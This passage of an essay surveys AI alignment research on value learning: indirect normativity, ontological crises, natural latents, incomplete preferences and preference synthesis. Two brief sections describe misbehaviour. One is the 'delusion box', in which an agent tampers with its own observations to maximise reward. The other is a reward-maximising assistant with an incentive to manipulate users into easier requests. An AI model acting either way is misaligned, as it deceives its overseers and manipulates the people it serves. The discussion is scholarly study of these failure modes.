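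1. Collect detailed records of a particular person's brain, and consider all programs that reproduce those records, giving more weight to shorter ones. This defines how the person would respond to new experiences.
2. Describe a virtual environment in which the simulated person can think for as long as she likes, with a computer of unlimited power. She can use it to run copies of herself or to simulate other people who might help.
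3. When she has finished, she writes down a utility function U. The AI's goal is to maximise U.

Nobody has to run this simulation, and no real computer could. The AI treats U as a well-defined but unknown mathematical object and makes reasonable guesses about it. For instance, it might be very confident that a decent person would not end her deliberation by choosing a function that rewards human extinction.

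Christiano's proposal avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because nobody has to divide the person into a planner and a reward. It requires knowing only what the person would do, because she does the interpreting herself. If she is biased, she can study her biases and try to correct them before she writes anything down.

In exchange, he gives up any account of what makes the result an improvement. If she goes mad after a simulated century, or accepts a bad argument, the function she writes is still U by definition. Enoch's question about the watch applies in full. The designers can reduce the danger by choosing a sensible person and a good environment, but they have to judge for themselves what is sensible and good. The records may also not identify her uniquely, since two programs can behave identically in a laboratory and differently after a thousand years in a virtual room.

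The definition is also much narrower than a theory of ideal successors, because it works only for an agent that can understand the task and carry it out. The parcel program can't. If we put it in Christiano's room, it would still wait for a traffic report and then choose a road.

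## Utility functions stated in terms of a mistaken picture of the world

Correcting Fred's belief about the diamond didn't change his utility function, because the better-informed AI also believed in diamonds and boxes. Other corrections remove the things an agent cares about from its picture of the world. Suppose a nurse maximises expected utility, assigning 1 to a patient whose soul is at peace and 0 to one whose soul is troubled. If a better-informed successor knows that there are no souls, none of the outcomes it predicts appears in her utility function.

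The nurse could give every outcome without souls the same utility, c. If she is certain that there are no souls, all her acts then have the same expected utility. If she is only 99% sure, and her acts make no difference to whether souls exist, the expected utility of an act a is:

0.01 × EU(a, if there are souls) + 0.99 × c.

The second term is the same for every act, so she would go on choosing exactly as she did before she had any doubts.

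An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to model the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent adopts a new ontology to which its old goal does not clearly apply. In his example, an agent that believes in classical physics wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined.

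When an agent's utility function is stated in terms of a mistaken picture of the world, its present utilities don't cover the outcomes that its possible successors will bring about. This undermines the argument that an expected-utility maximiser would keep its utility function.

### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc looked for a systematic way to translate a utility function from one model of the world to another. Each model has finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. The two models can be compared because they use the same acts and observations.

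1. Write each model as tables of probabilities. T₀ˣ gives the old model's probability of moving from one state to another after act x, and A₀ gives its probability of each observation in each state. T₁ˣ and A₁ do the same for the new model.
2. Consider pairs of maps between the states. The map φ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and ψ gives each old state a distribution over new ones.
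3. Choose the pair with the lowest score: Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).
4. Give each new state s the utility U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U₀(r), summed over all old states r.

The product ψT₀ˣφ is a prediction by a roundabout route. It translates a new state into old ones, applies the old model, and translates the result back. D measures how far such a prediction is from the direct one, by adding up p × ln(p/q) over all results and starting states, where p is the direct probability and q the roundabout one. D is 0 if they always agree. (The formula printed in the paper translates the observations too, although they are the same in both models. This version follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

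Suppose the nurse's old model has two states. A patient whose soul is at peace looks calm, and one whose soul is troubled looks distressed. Either state persists if she waits, and medicine always brings peace. Her new model has three brain states:

| New state | Looks | An hour later, if she waits | An hour later, with medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | Calm | Contented or dazed, 50% each | Contented or dazed, 50% each |
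| Dazed | Calm | Contented or dazed, 50% each | Contented or dazed, 50% each |
| Distressed | Distressed | Distressed | Contented or dazed, 50% each |

The best φ sends "contented" and "dazed" to "soul at peace", and "distressed" to "soul troubled". The best ψ sends "soul at peace" to "contented" or "dazed" with probability 50% each, and "soul troubled" to "distressed". We can check one entry by starting with a dazed patient and waiting. φ translates the patient into a soul at peace, the old model predicts that the soul will stay at peace, and ψ translates this back into a 50% chance each of "contented" and "dazed". The new model predicts the same.

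All the other entries match too, so the score is 0, and no other pair of maps scores as well. If φ instead split "dazed" evenly between the two old states, the old model would give a calm face a probability of 1/2 where the new model gives it a probability of 1. That mismatch alone would add ln 2, or about 0.69, to the score.

The new utilities are therefore 1 for contented, 1 for dazed and 0 for distressed. The procedure can't find a better match between the two models, but the nurse might still be appalled by a successor that doesn't care whether her patients are contented or dazed. Her old utility function doesn't rank these two states, because she had never distinguished them.

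De Blanc tested the procedure on a corridor that an agent believes has four locations but actually has five. The agent can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The search started from random maps and improved them in small steps, and it stopped at several different solutions. In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one, and the new middle location corresponds to the second old location with probability 0.503 and the third with probability 0.496. An agent that wanted to stand at the right end should still do so, which seems correct. If it had wanted to stand in the third location, the translated utility function would assign 1 to the new fourth location and about 0.5 to the middle one.

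### Where the procedure fails

Sometimes no good map exists. Suppose contented, dazed and distressed patients each stayed as they were whenever the nurse waited. A prediction that passes through only two old states can give the three new states an average chance of persisting of at most 2/3, so every pair of maps scores at least 3 × ln 1.5, or about 1.2. De Blanc set no maximum acceptable score, so the procedure still returns the lowest-scoring pair.

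In other cases several maps are equally good. Suppose the nurse also cares whether the souls of the dead are saved or damned. She believes that the living cannot tell which has happened and that she cannot change it. Her new model has three states for a dead patient: buried, cremated and lost at sea. For any map from these to "saved" and "damned", there is another that swaps the two and has the same score. If one map gives the three new states utilities of 1, 1 and 0, the other gives them 0, 0 and 1. De Blanc required the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the states' labels, so the procedure provides no basis for choosing between the two maps.

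He called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. It also gives mismatches in states the agent cares about no more weight than other mismatches. Changing the weights might change which map the method selects.

### Avoiding the translation

One way to avoid the crisis is to define utility over percepts, the agent's observations, which remain the same whatever the agent learns about the world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, does this by maximising a reward it receives as part of its input. The nurse's successor might similarly value the sight of calm faces. De Blanc objected that an agent's builders care about its environment, and that the agent may learn to manipulate whatever reports on that environment.

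*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) discusses a version of this objection by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them, so that it can always observe the maximum reward of 1. If the agent averages a reward of 0.5 without the box and assigns probability p to the box existing, then using the box is worth at least p and not using it is worth at most 0.5p + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box once p is above 2/3.

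Hibbard's alternative has two steps. The agent finds q, the model that best explains its history h of acts and observations, taking into account how plausible each model was beforehand. It then calculates utility from the hidden states in that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z), summed over all possible histories z of the hidden states.

Suppose this agent is a nurse who puts on glasses that make every face look calm. Her history includes putting them on, so her model can allow for their effect. If the model assigns a 30% probability to a patient being contented, and only contentment has value, the utility is 0.3 with or without the glasses.

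However, whoever writes the utility function doesn't yet know what q will contain. Hibbard proposed matching specifications, such as text descriptions or pictures, to structures in the learned model. He admitted that they might match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. A specification of a person would probably match something, but one of a soul would not. The proposal avoids self-delusion in his examples, but it relies on the matching procedure to translate the specifications into the model's terms.

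*A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* starts from a similar worry, that it may be hard to detect humans or even paperclips in an unknown physics. It proposes an agent that values certain strings of bits, such as one that describes a paperclip, and tries to make them more probable under a mathematical distribution over all strings. A commenter objected that the physical state of a computer memory storing a string looks nothing like the string. Someone still has to specify how to read the memory, which may take more information than describing the universe.

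### Dai on humans

Wei Dai had told Nesov that he could not state his preferences before settling what reality is. He returned to the subject in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), which describes a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. The robot's model of the world contains everyday objects, and its utility function is about coins. A prankster replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function can't process the new input.

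Dai thought that people are in a similar position. In everyday life we treat ourselves, other people and inanimate matter as basic kinds of thing. We also treat pain as a label attached to a person, although physics contains no such labels. Even selfishness depends on this ontology. A person can be selfish by favoring the object marked "self" in her model, but an AI whose model contained only particles would first need a detailed description of itself.

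People can still make decisions after learning that their ontology is mistaken, because they go on using it and consult physics only when it is useful. Dai called this clever, but doubted it would work in a future where people have countless copies of themselves or merge into group minds. He hoped someone might discover a general algorithm for moving between ontologies, but took seriously the possibility that no principled translation exists, since evolution put our present models together haphazardly.

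He did not think that losing faith in God was a severe crisis, although the LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* treats it as a clear example. An ontology without gods is a special case of one with gods, where the number of gods is zero. The same can be said of souls. The nurse's utility function still applies if there are no souls, but it then gives every act the same value, so only her other values can guide her.

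That may still be a large change. One commenter considered a believer who puts avoiding God's displeasure above everything else, however small the risk. She violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, and her other values almost never affect what she does. If she loses her faith, she has to rely on values she has hardly used. Another commenter argued that finding out that something in one's ontology is unreal is much harder to deal with than finding out that it isn't fundamental. A utility function about chairs can in principle become one about particles, because chairs are made of particles, but one about souls can't be translated this way if souls don't exist.

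### What a person's variables refer to

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* considers the translation from a person's model to an AI's. Most of the things people value are latent variables, which they infer rather than observe directly. For example, the nurse infers a patient's happiness from his face, and cares about the happiness itself rather than her estimate of it. But the happiness she cares about is also a variable in her model, and the world may contain nothing that corresponds to it.

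An AI trying to help a person may make wrong predictions if it uses their model of the world, but if it uses its own model, their utility function may have no inputs. The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what "correspond" means.

Asking people for their opinions doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI asks people to rank possible worlds based on pictures. They rank a world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they don't notice massacres that nobody reported. The AI might conclude that people prefer unreported massacres to reported ones. Behaviour may not reveal what people value either. They can value the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, so none of their choices show how much they value it.

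Wentworth accepted that some latent variables, such as ghosts, probably have no referent. Others clearly have one. An alien with a very different model could still notice that trees are a repeating pattern, and that examining one helps to predict the others. His approach works best for such patterns, but an objection remains even there. Finding what "tree" refers to doesn't show that the person would want the AI to use that referent in every case, especially if she trusts her own model more than the AI's. (June Ku's construction includes its own account of what a brain's concepts refer to.)

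### When two models must share concepts

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, one agent's latent variable must be translatable into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as a patient's face and voice. Each agent also has a latent variable that explains everything the two observables have in common, so X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation.

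Alice's latent also satisfies redundancy if either observable alone is enough to work it out. A latent that satisfies both conditions is natural. The theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of whatever mediating latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural.

To see why, suppose Alice's latent is natural. The face and the voice each reveal its value, so that value is part of what they have in common. Bob's latent explains everything they have in common, so it must determine the value of Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent is a function of whichever one he uses only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it alone.

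The temperature of a gas is approximately natural. Any reasonably large portion of the gas is enough to measure it, and the details of portions far from each other are independent given the temperature. The theorem holds approximately when its conditions do. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually agree, and the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about her result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

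This could preserve part of what the nurse values. If "the soul's peace" is whatever her patients' faces and voices both reveal, a successor that explains the same faces and voices in terms of brain states must have variables that determine it. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this for the soul's survival after death, which neither the face nor the voice reveals.

The assumptions are also hard to meet for an agent with a mistaken picture of the world. The two agents must make the same predictions about the observables and agree on how to divide them, but agents often change their ontology because the old one predicted badly. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* notes that one version of the argument also assumes the agents' latents are related only through the data, though other assumptions can replace this one. Natural latents also don't always exist, and a reviewer of the earlier essay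 *Natural Latents* called it an open question which environments and agents produce many of them.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) allows many latent variables at once. *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) illustrates it with 36 points that form four clusters in two groups. One model generates all the points from a single large random vector. Another has separate variables for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the shape the clusters share. For any set of points, one can compare the total information in the variables that contribute to it with the information in the points themselves. The single vector does badly on small sets, because describing even one point requires the whole vector, while the separate variables do much better.

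A model is a perfect condensation if the two amounts are equal for every set. Any two perfect condensations of the same data contain the same concepts, where a concept is a variable together with the more general variables above it. Agreement on natural latents is a special case of this result. Perfect condensation is rare because it must be possible to work out each variable from a single relevant observation.

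Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) considers looser conditions. If the variables are well separated, the variables in two models should match one to one. Otherwise, each variable in one model may correspond to a small group of variables in the other. This happens when two people divide the same random walk into stretches at different points. Eisenstat's clearest example of the looser conditions uses sums of rolls of biased dice, and he wanted less artificial examples.

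A related result starts from an agent's success instead of its observations. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), if an agent does nearly as well as possible after each of a wide range of changes to its environment, its behaviour almost always determines an approximate causal model of the parts that matter for its utility. Two such agents with the same goal would therefore agree about those parts. But the result requires a known utility function over variables that really exist, so we can't use it to work out what the nurse should value in place of souls.

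### Whether the agent's description fixes the translation

Suppose a second nurse starts with the same model of the world and the same utility function as the first. When they learn that there are no souls, one decides that she had always cared about contented minds, and the other decides that nothing she cared about exists. They share an agent type and a trait, so a function I(T, θ) must give them the same ideal successor, although each would reject the successor the other would choose.

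A defender of the theory could answer that the nurses differed from the start, because a full description of each would include how she responds to such discoveries. That is plausible, and de Blanc suggested studying how people reinterpret their values. The trait would then be a utility function plus a rule for extending it to new ontologies. But the analyst would have to decide which of a nurse's responses express her rule and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty in separating values from biases.

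Another option is to choose an ontology broad enough to describe any world, as Kosoy does by defining utilities over computations. Such a utility function never needs translating, but someone still has to express the nurse's concern for souls in terms of computations.

The structure of the world can determine part of the translation. If the nurse's idea of peace is a natural latent, any successor that meets the theorem's conditions can find what it refers to. She still has to choose whether to go on valuing that, unless she already has a rule that decides this. If she has never thought about the difference between contented patients and dazed ones, she may have no such rule, and her old utility function gives her no reason to prefer a successor that tells them apart.

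## Agents of other types, humans among them

The nurse had a utility function that her successor could keep, although part of it was about something that doesn't exist. Many agents have no utility function. The humans whose values the theory was meant to find are probably among them, because humans do not choose like expected-utility maximisers.

### Choices that fit no utility function

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known evidence in 1953. It consists of two choices:

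- $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first answer requires u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10 × u($5m), which simplifies to 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m). The second answer requires the opposite inequality. When Kahneman and Tversky gave 72 people a version with much smaller sums, 82% took the certain prize in the first choice and 83% took the riskier gamble in the second.

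If such a person's successor is to maximise expected utility over sums of money, it must change one of her answers. It could take the gamble in the first choice or the smaller prize in the second, and her answers don't determine which. Both answers can stay if the outcomes are described in more detail, so that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than just winning nothing. That description is accurate if she cares about avoiding this regret for its own sake. If she thinks the regret is silly, it is a bias the successor should lose. So someone has to decide whether the regret is a bias before changing her answers.

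Muehlhauser hoped that neuroscience could explain such inconsistencies. In *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012), he drew on research that attributes human choices to three valuation systems. The Pavlovian system triggers inborn responses, such as approaching whatever signals food. The habit system repeats acts that have paid off before. The goal-directed system predicts the results of an act and evaluates them.

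These systems can lead to different actions. A rat that has pressed a lever for food many times may keep pressing after an experimenter has made the food repellent to it. In one experiment, chicks kept running after a cup of food that retreated twice as fast as they approached and came nearer when they backed away.

Muehlhauser suggested that people might, on reflection, reject the first two systems' evaluations and keep those of the goal-directed system, which most resembles a utility function. The smoker's successor would then lose her craving, which is largely habit, and keep her wish to be healthy. But the goal-directed system may get many of its values from the other two. A person who plans a good dinner relies on an inborn liking for certain tastes, and she may not want a successor without it. The goal-directed system's own evaluations may also be inconsistent or leave some options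 unranked.

### Preferences with gaps

An agent can lack a utility function without contradicting itself. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good, in which case her preferences are incomplete. They cite experiments in which people's choices showed incomplete preferences.

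Let A be staying, A+ staying with slightly more savings, and B moving. Suppose a person has two utility functions, u₁ for security and u₂ for freedom with enough to live on, and prefers one option to another only if it scores higher on both.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ | Value with weight w on u₁ and 1 − w on u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 − w |
| A+ | 2 | 3 | 3 − w |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2w |

She prefers A+ to A, because both functions rank A+ higher. The functions rank B differently relative to A and A+, so she can't rank B against either option. This is different from finding B and A equally good, in which case she would prefer A+ to B, because she prefers A+ to A.

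A successor that maximises a weighted average of the two functions has complete preferences. It ranks B last if w is below 1/3, between A and A+ if w is between 1/3 and 2/3, and first if w is above 2/3. All these successors agree with every preference she has, and nothing about her determines w.

Utilities have no fixed units, so equal weights are not necessarily a fair default. If we multiply every value of u₂ by 10, for example, equal weights make A worth 10.5, A+ worth 16 and B worth 6.5, which moves B from second place to last.

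### Whether such an agent should complete its preferences

The main argument that she should have complete preferences is a money pump. Suppose she has A+ and someone offers her B in exchange. She may accept, since she doesn't prefer A+ to B. If she is then offered A for B, she may accept again, since she doesn't prefer B to A. She now has A, although she prefers A+ and could have kept it. An agent with complete preferences would have refused one of the swaps.

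In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave the most extensive defence of such arguments. He first argues for completeness and then uses it to argue for transitivity, continuity and independence. If his argument for completeness fails, his arguments for the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms lack a premise.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that an agent can protect itself by never choosing an option that it prefers less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A+ for B would then refuse A. It doesn't prefer A to B, so the rule never makes it act against its preferences. As *There are no coherence theorems* emphasises, a money-pump argument is not a theorem, because it relies on substantive assumptions about how agents choose, which may be false. Steve Petersen later formalised a rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences.

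Thornley's rule makes her choices depend on the past. Someone else with the same preferences who has B, but never had A+, may accept A. Gustafsson rejects this, since he holds that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the success of rules like Thornley's as a reason to doubt that principle. (The theorem about reflectively stable consequentialists can't settle the dispute, because one of its axioms also makes the past irrelevant.)

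There is a better argument for completion that concerns successors directly. Suppose she will receive one of two offers, each with probability ½:

- The first adds 3 to u₁ and subtracts 1 from u₂.
- The second subtracts 1 from u₁ and adds 3 to u₂.

Once an offer arrives, she has no preference between accepting and refusing it. But before she knows which offer will arrive, a successor that would accept either one has an expected gain of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 on each function, so she prefers it to a successor that would refuse both. Wentworth and Lorell argued in 2023 that agents with incomplete preferences have reason to make commitments of this kind, which bring their behaviour closer to that of an expected-utility maximiser.

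This gives her a reason to trade off the two functions, but it only partly determines the rate. A successor with any w between 1/4 and 3/4 would accept both offers, but one with w = 0.3 ranks B below A and one with w = 0.4 ranks B above A. She could also resolve to accept both offers and leave the rest of her preferences incomplete.

Some agents may serve their designers better with gaps in their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an AI assistant that receives a reward in each context, such as a user's current request, and maximises the total. It has an incentive to manipulate the user into making requests that are easier to satisfy. Building on Thornley's work on shutting down AI systems, they propose that the assistant have complete preferences within any given sequence of contexts but none between different sequences. It would then do each task well without trying to influence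 which tasks it gets. A theory whose ideal successor was always an expected-utility maximiser would undo this design. The assistant's preferences would permit that change but not require it.

### Wei Dai's master and slave

The successor derived for a human depends on what type of agent the human is assumed to be. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), Wei Dai described a toy model of a human, which he offered as a test for anyone who claimed they could extract or extrapolate human values.

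His agent has two parts. The master stands for the unconscious mind and wants health, sex, status and power. It can't act or speak. It controls the slave, the conscious mind, by giving it pleasure and pain and by rewriting what it values. The slave chooses what the agent does and says, and doesn't know that the master exists. For instance, the master may make the slave love number theory because mathematics is a route to status. If mathematics stops bringing status, the slave suddenly finds it pointless and feels drawn to politics and philanthropy.

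The model explains why people can sincerely say that they want power only to do good, then lose interest in doing good once their power is secure. Dai saw three ways to say what such an agent values:

- Treat it as one agent, whose real values are the master's. The slave's love of mathematics is then only a means. This gives a stable and fairly simple utility function, but the person would probably be appalled by a successor that pursued only health, sex, status and power.
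- Use the slave's values, perhaps because only the slave is conscious. The result then depends on the day of the extraction. An altruist may become a successor that stays altruistic forever, whereas the same person a year later may not.
- Find a compromise between the two. Dai was unsure what would justify one, and it would need an exchange rate between the master's values and the slave's.

The agent contains two good candidates for a utility function, so the difficulty is more than a lack of information. We have stipulated everything about how the agent works, including which part has which goal, and that still doesn't settle which of the three answers is right.

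### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong's research agenda of 2019 describes a way to construct a single utility function from a person's many inconsistent and incomplete preferences. He starts from the planner–reward theorem, which rules out extracting values from behaviour alone, and adds the assumption that a person's preferences are in her mental models. In Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he explains that people may lie about what they want or act against it, but usually still represent one option as better in their heads. The procedure has five steps:

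1. Find her partial preferences. Each compares two situations in a small model that leaves out most of the world, such as seeing a film with a friend or without one. Brief hypothetical questions can reveal them, provided that the questions don't lead her through an argument that changes her mind. Each preference has a weight, which is its strength.
2. Work out what the parts of her models refer to. If someone thinks a pattern of brain activity represents hunger, it should predict that she will eat.
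3. Group similar preferences and extend them to situations she hasn't considered. Her views about this film and this friend become views about films and company in general.
4. Put the preferences on a common scale and combine them by weight. By default, preferences about the world are added. For preferences about her own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, Armstrong uses a smoothed version of the minimum. A sum treats scores of 10 and 0 like scores of 5 and 5, but a minimum prefers the second pair, so no part of her identity is given up for another.
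5. Apply her preferences about her preferences. These can change the weights of the others and even the method of combining them.

According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, the aggregation runs from the top down, so preferences at each level can change the procedure for the levels below.

The common scale in the fourth step supplies the missing w. Armstrong sets the average outcome to 0 and the best to 1, though he says he has found no scale with all the properties he would like. For the choice between staying and moving, u₁ becomes −1, 0 and 1 for A, A+ and B, and u₂ becomes 0, 1 and −1. The totals are −1, 1 and 0, so A+ ranks highest, followed by B and then A.

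Suppose there is a fourth option, C, with a u₁ of 9 and a u₂ of 2. The average and maximum of u₁ both rise, which shrinks the differences between the other options. The new totals are about −0.52 for A, 0.67 for A+, −1.14 for B and 1 for C. B is now below A, although neither has changed. Adding C has therefore changed whether the person's successor would rather leave the country or stay, even though she may never have thought about C.

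Armstrong also found a fault in simply adding normalised preferences. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* explains that two options can get the same score even though the only direct comparison between them favours one. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to D and B to E, all equally strongly. If each preference adds half a point to the better option and subtracts half a point from the worse, A scores 0.5. B loses half a point once and gains it twice, so it also scores 0.5.

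His later method chooses utilities whose differences fit the weights as closely as possible. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies it to a robot that sorts blue eggs, called bleggs, and red cubes, called rubes. The robot has weighted preferences about whether each object ends up in the correct bin, in the wrong bin, on the floor or on a conveyor belt. Suppose it prefers the correct bin to the wrong one by 1, the correct bin to the floor by 0.7 and the floor to the wrong bin by 0.5. The direct comparison gives a difference of 1 between the bins, but adding the two comparisons with the floor gives 1.2. Minimising the squared errors gives a difference of about 1.07.

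The robot dislikes seeing a blegg move along the belt, but has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg elsewhere. Armstrong's default fills this gap by giving both categories the same average value. If each of the belt's four positions is worth 1 less than the one before and the average is 0, the positions are worth 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The robot would therefore gain by putting a blegg at the start of the belt, which it never wanted to do. Armstrong calls the belt values odd and says that, by common sense, they should never be positive.

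In this case, the robot's higher-order preferences remove the problem. It wants only preferences involving the bins to matter, strongly enough to reduce the weight of the belt preferences to zero. It also wants to treat bleggs and rubes alike, but not strongly enough to make them fully equal. Both corrections come from the robot's own preferences, as a theory of ideal successors requires. A robot without the first preference would keep the odd values.

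Extending preferences to new cases depends on defaults too. If a purple cube arrives, the robot could ignore it, count it partly as a rube, or sort it into a separate bin. *Full toy model for preference learning* leaves the choice to the learning algorithm, to further defaults or to the robot's higher-order preferences.

Armstrong aims for an adequate utility function that avoids disasters, and doesn't claim that the result is uniquely correct. He expects many ways of doing the synthesis to be good enough. He told the Future of Life Institute that an AI giving 50% weight each to total and average utilitarianism would produce a very different world from one using 45% and 55%, but that people who feel roughly evenly split should find both acceptable. That seems reasonable when the person has no view about small changes in the weights. It is less reassuring near a threshold, where a small change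 in w can decide whether she emigrates.

He also rejects the search for reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's preferences agree with each other and with her preferences about those preferences. She could easily reach it by having very simple preferences, or none, and he thinks losing something she values is a worse risk than leaving some inconsistency. He wants a utility function because preferences that don't form one tend to drift, depending on the order in which choices come up. He estimated a 10% chance that the whole approach would work and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches.

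People often reject a value just because somebody else tells them they hold it, and the procedure cannot handle this preference. If an AI tells a person what her synthesised utility function is, she may well answer that it is wrong, and that answer itself expresses one of her preferences. Armstrong considered involving her in the construction so that she would be more likely to accept the result.

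### Reward circuits and learned values

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, divides the brain into two subsystems according to whether their content is learned or inborn. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he argues that the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, makes up about 96% of the human brain by volume and starts life with no useful knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn drives and reactions. It sends the signals that train the learning subsystem, including rewards for eating when hungry and for certain kinds of social contact.

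The learning subsystem produces thoughts and plans, and learns to predict how the steering subsystem will respond to them. Plans that seem good on this basis tend to become actions. An adult's desires therefore come from both her inborn reward circuits and her experiences. Someone who has never taken heroin may know that it would be extremely rewarding and still find the idea repulsive.

This suggests two traits a successor could preserve. If the trait is the set of inborn circuits, a successor could keep them and relearn its values from better experiences, but it might grow up to despise what the original person loved. If the trait is what the person has learned, the successor would keep her attachments along with any accidents of her upbringing. It would also need either the steering subsystem, which could keep changing those attachments, or a replacement for it.

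Byrnes's account does help to distinguish the smoker's two desires. He explains the desires people endorse as, roughly, the ones they like the idea of having. The smoker likes the thought of a cigarette but not the thought of herself as a smoker. This is a real difference between her desires, though it doesn't establish that the endorsed one should take priority.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, also starts from learning by reward. A shard is a set of learned computations that influences decisions in situations like those where rewards formed it. Suppose a baby gets juice and his brain's response to the sugar reinforces whatever led him to reach for it. At first, this makes him reach for juice he can see. Later, he may form plans to get juice from another room. An adult has many shards, such as ones for food, friends and honesty, and competition or compromise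 among them determines which plan the adult follows.

If humans are of this type, a person's ideal successor might be the agreement her shards would reach. But their influence depends on the situation. A smoker's shard for health may prevail at the doctor's office, while her shard for cigarettes may prevail outside a bar. To derive one successor, we would have to choose where she reflects or decide how much influence each shard should have. If the agreement comes from careful discussion, the shards that are active when she thinks in words may have an unfair advantage.

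The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticises this picture for neglecting how values become more systematic. In *Value Systematization* (2023), he argues that agents come to treat their earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. A child who dislikes lying, cheating and breaking promises may conclude that all three are ways of disrespecting people. She then values respect, which may justify a kind lie that she would earlier have condemned. A compromise between three shards, by contrast, would keep all three.

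If Ngo is right, a person's own development tends towards something like a utility function, which would make an expected-utility maximiser a more natural successor. But several simple values may fit the same earlier values. The child could instead have concluded that lying, cheating and breaking promises all damage trust. She would then not object to betraying someone who could never find out, which respect would rule out. Armstrong's worry about simplicity also applies, because each generalisation can discard something she cared about.

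### Starting from reasons instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is always a mistake to start from preferences when building a successor. A preference only ranks one option above another. People form preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, beauty and health, often only when they have to choose. Someone who records all of a person's preferences may therefore still not know how that person would judge a new case, or why.

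They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each relevant value. She then weighs the evaluations against each other as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she chooses based on the resulting order. For the woman who may emigrate, u₁ and u₂ would summarize the first stage. The second stage might give w a definite value when she buys groceries but leave it open when she chooses between security and political freedom.

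A person's values can also be more complicated than a score for some visible feature. Deciding whether an act is helpful, for example, requires working out what someone else is trying to do and whether the act contributes to it. A successor that understood this could apply helpfulness to cases the person had never met, where a successor with only a list of her past choices would have to guess.

To explain a person's mistakes, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend resource rationality, a theory that treats many biases as sensible uses of limited time and computing power. Habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. The theory suggests a clear way to improve a person's decisions, which is to ask what the same person would choose with more time to think. The researchers hope it will also separate goals from errors better than a preference for simple explanations does. It is still an assumption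 about how people err, and it favours interpreting them as reasonable.

However, more thinking time can't settle every change in values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish learning more about what one already wants from taking up a new way of life or adapting one's wishes to oppressive conditions. The last two can happen without better information, so someone has to judge which changes are legitimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that there is no obvious way to do this.

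Expected utility theory covers how an agent should pursue its preferences, not which preferences it should have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and think the people affected should negotiate these standards. That would be a large departure from reflective decision theory, because the standard for an assistant's behaviour would come from an agreement between people, and no description of the assistant or of any one of those people would contain it.

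## June Ku's construction: from a brain to its rational values

June Ku, who came to AI safety from academic philosophy and programming, tried to write down the whole derivation from a human brain to the values it ought to have. She published the project as code under the name MetaEthical.AI. In her announcement, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), she sums it up as "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is Marcus Hutter's model of a universal agent, an ideal that no real computer could run.

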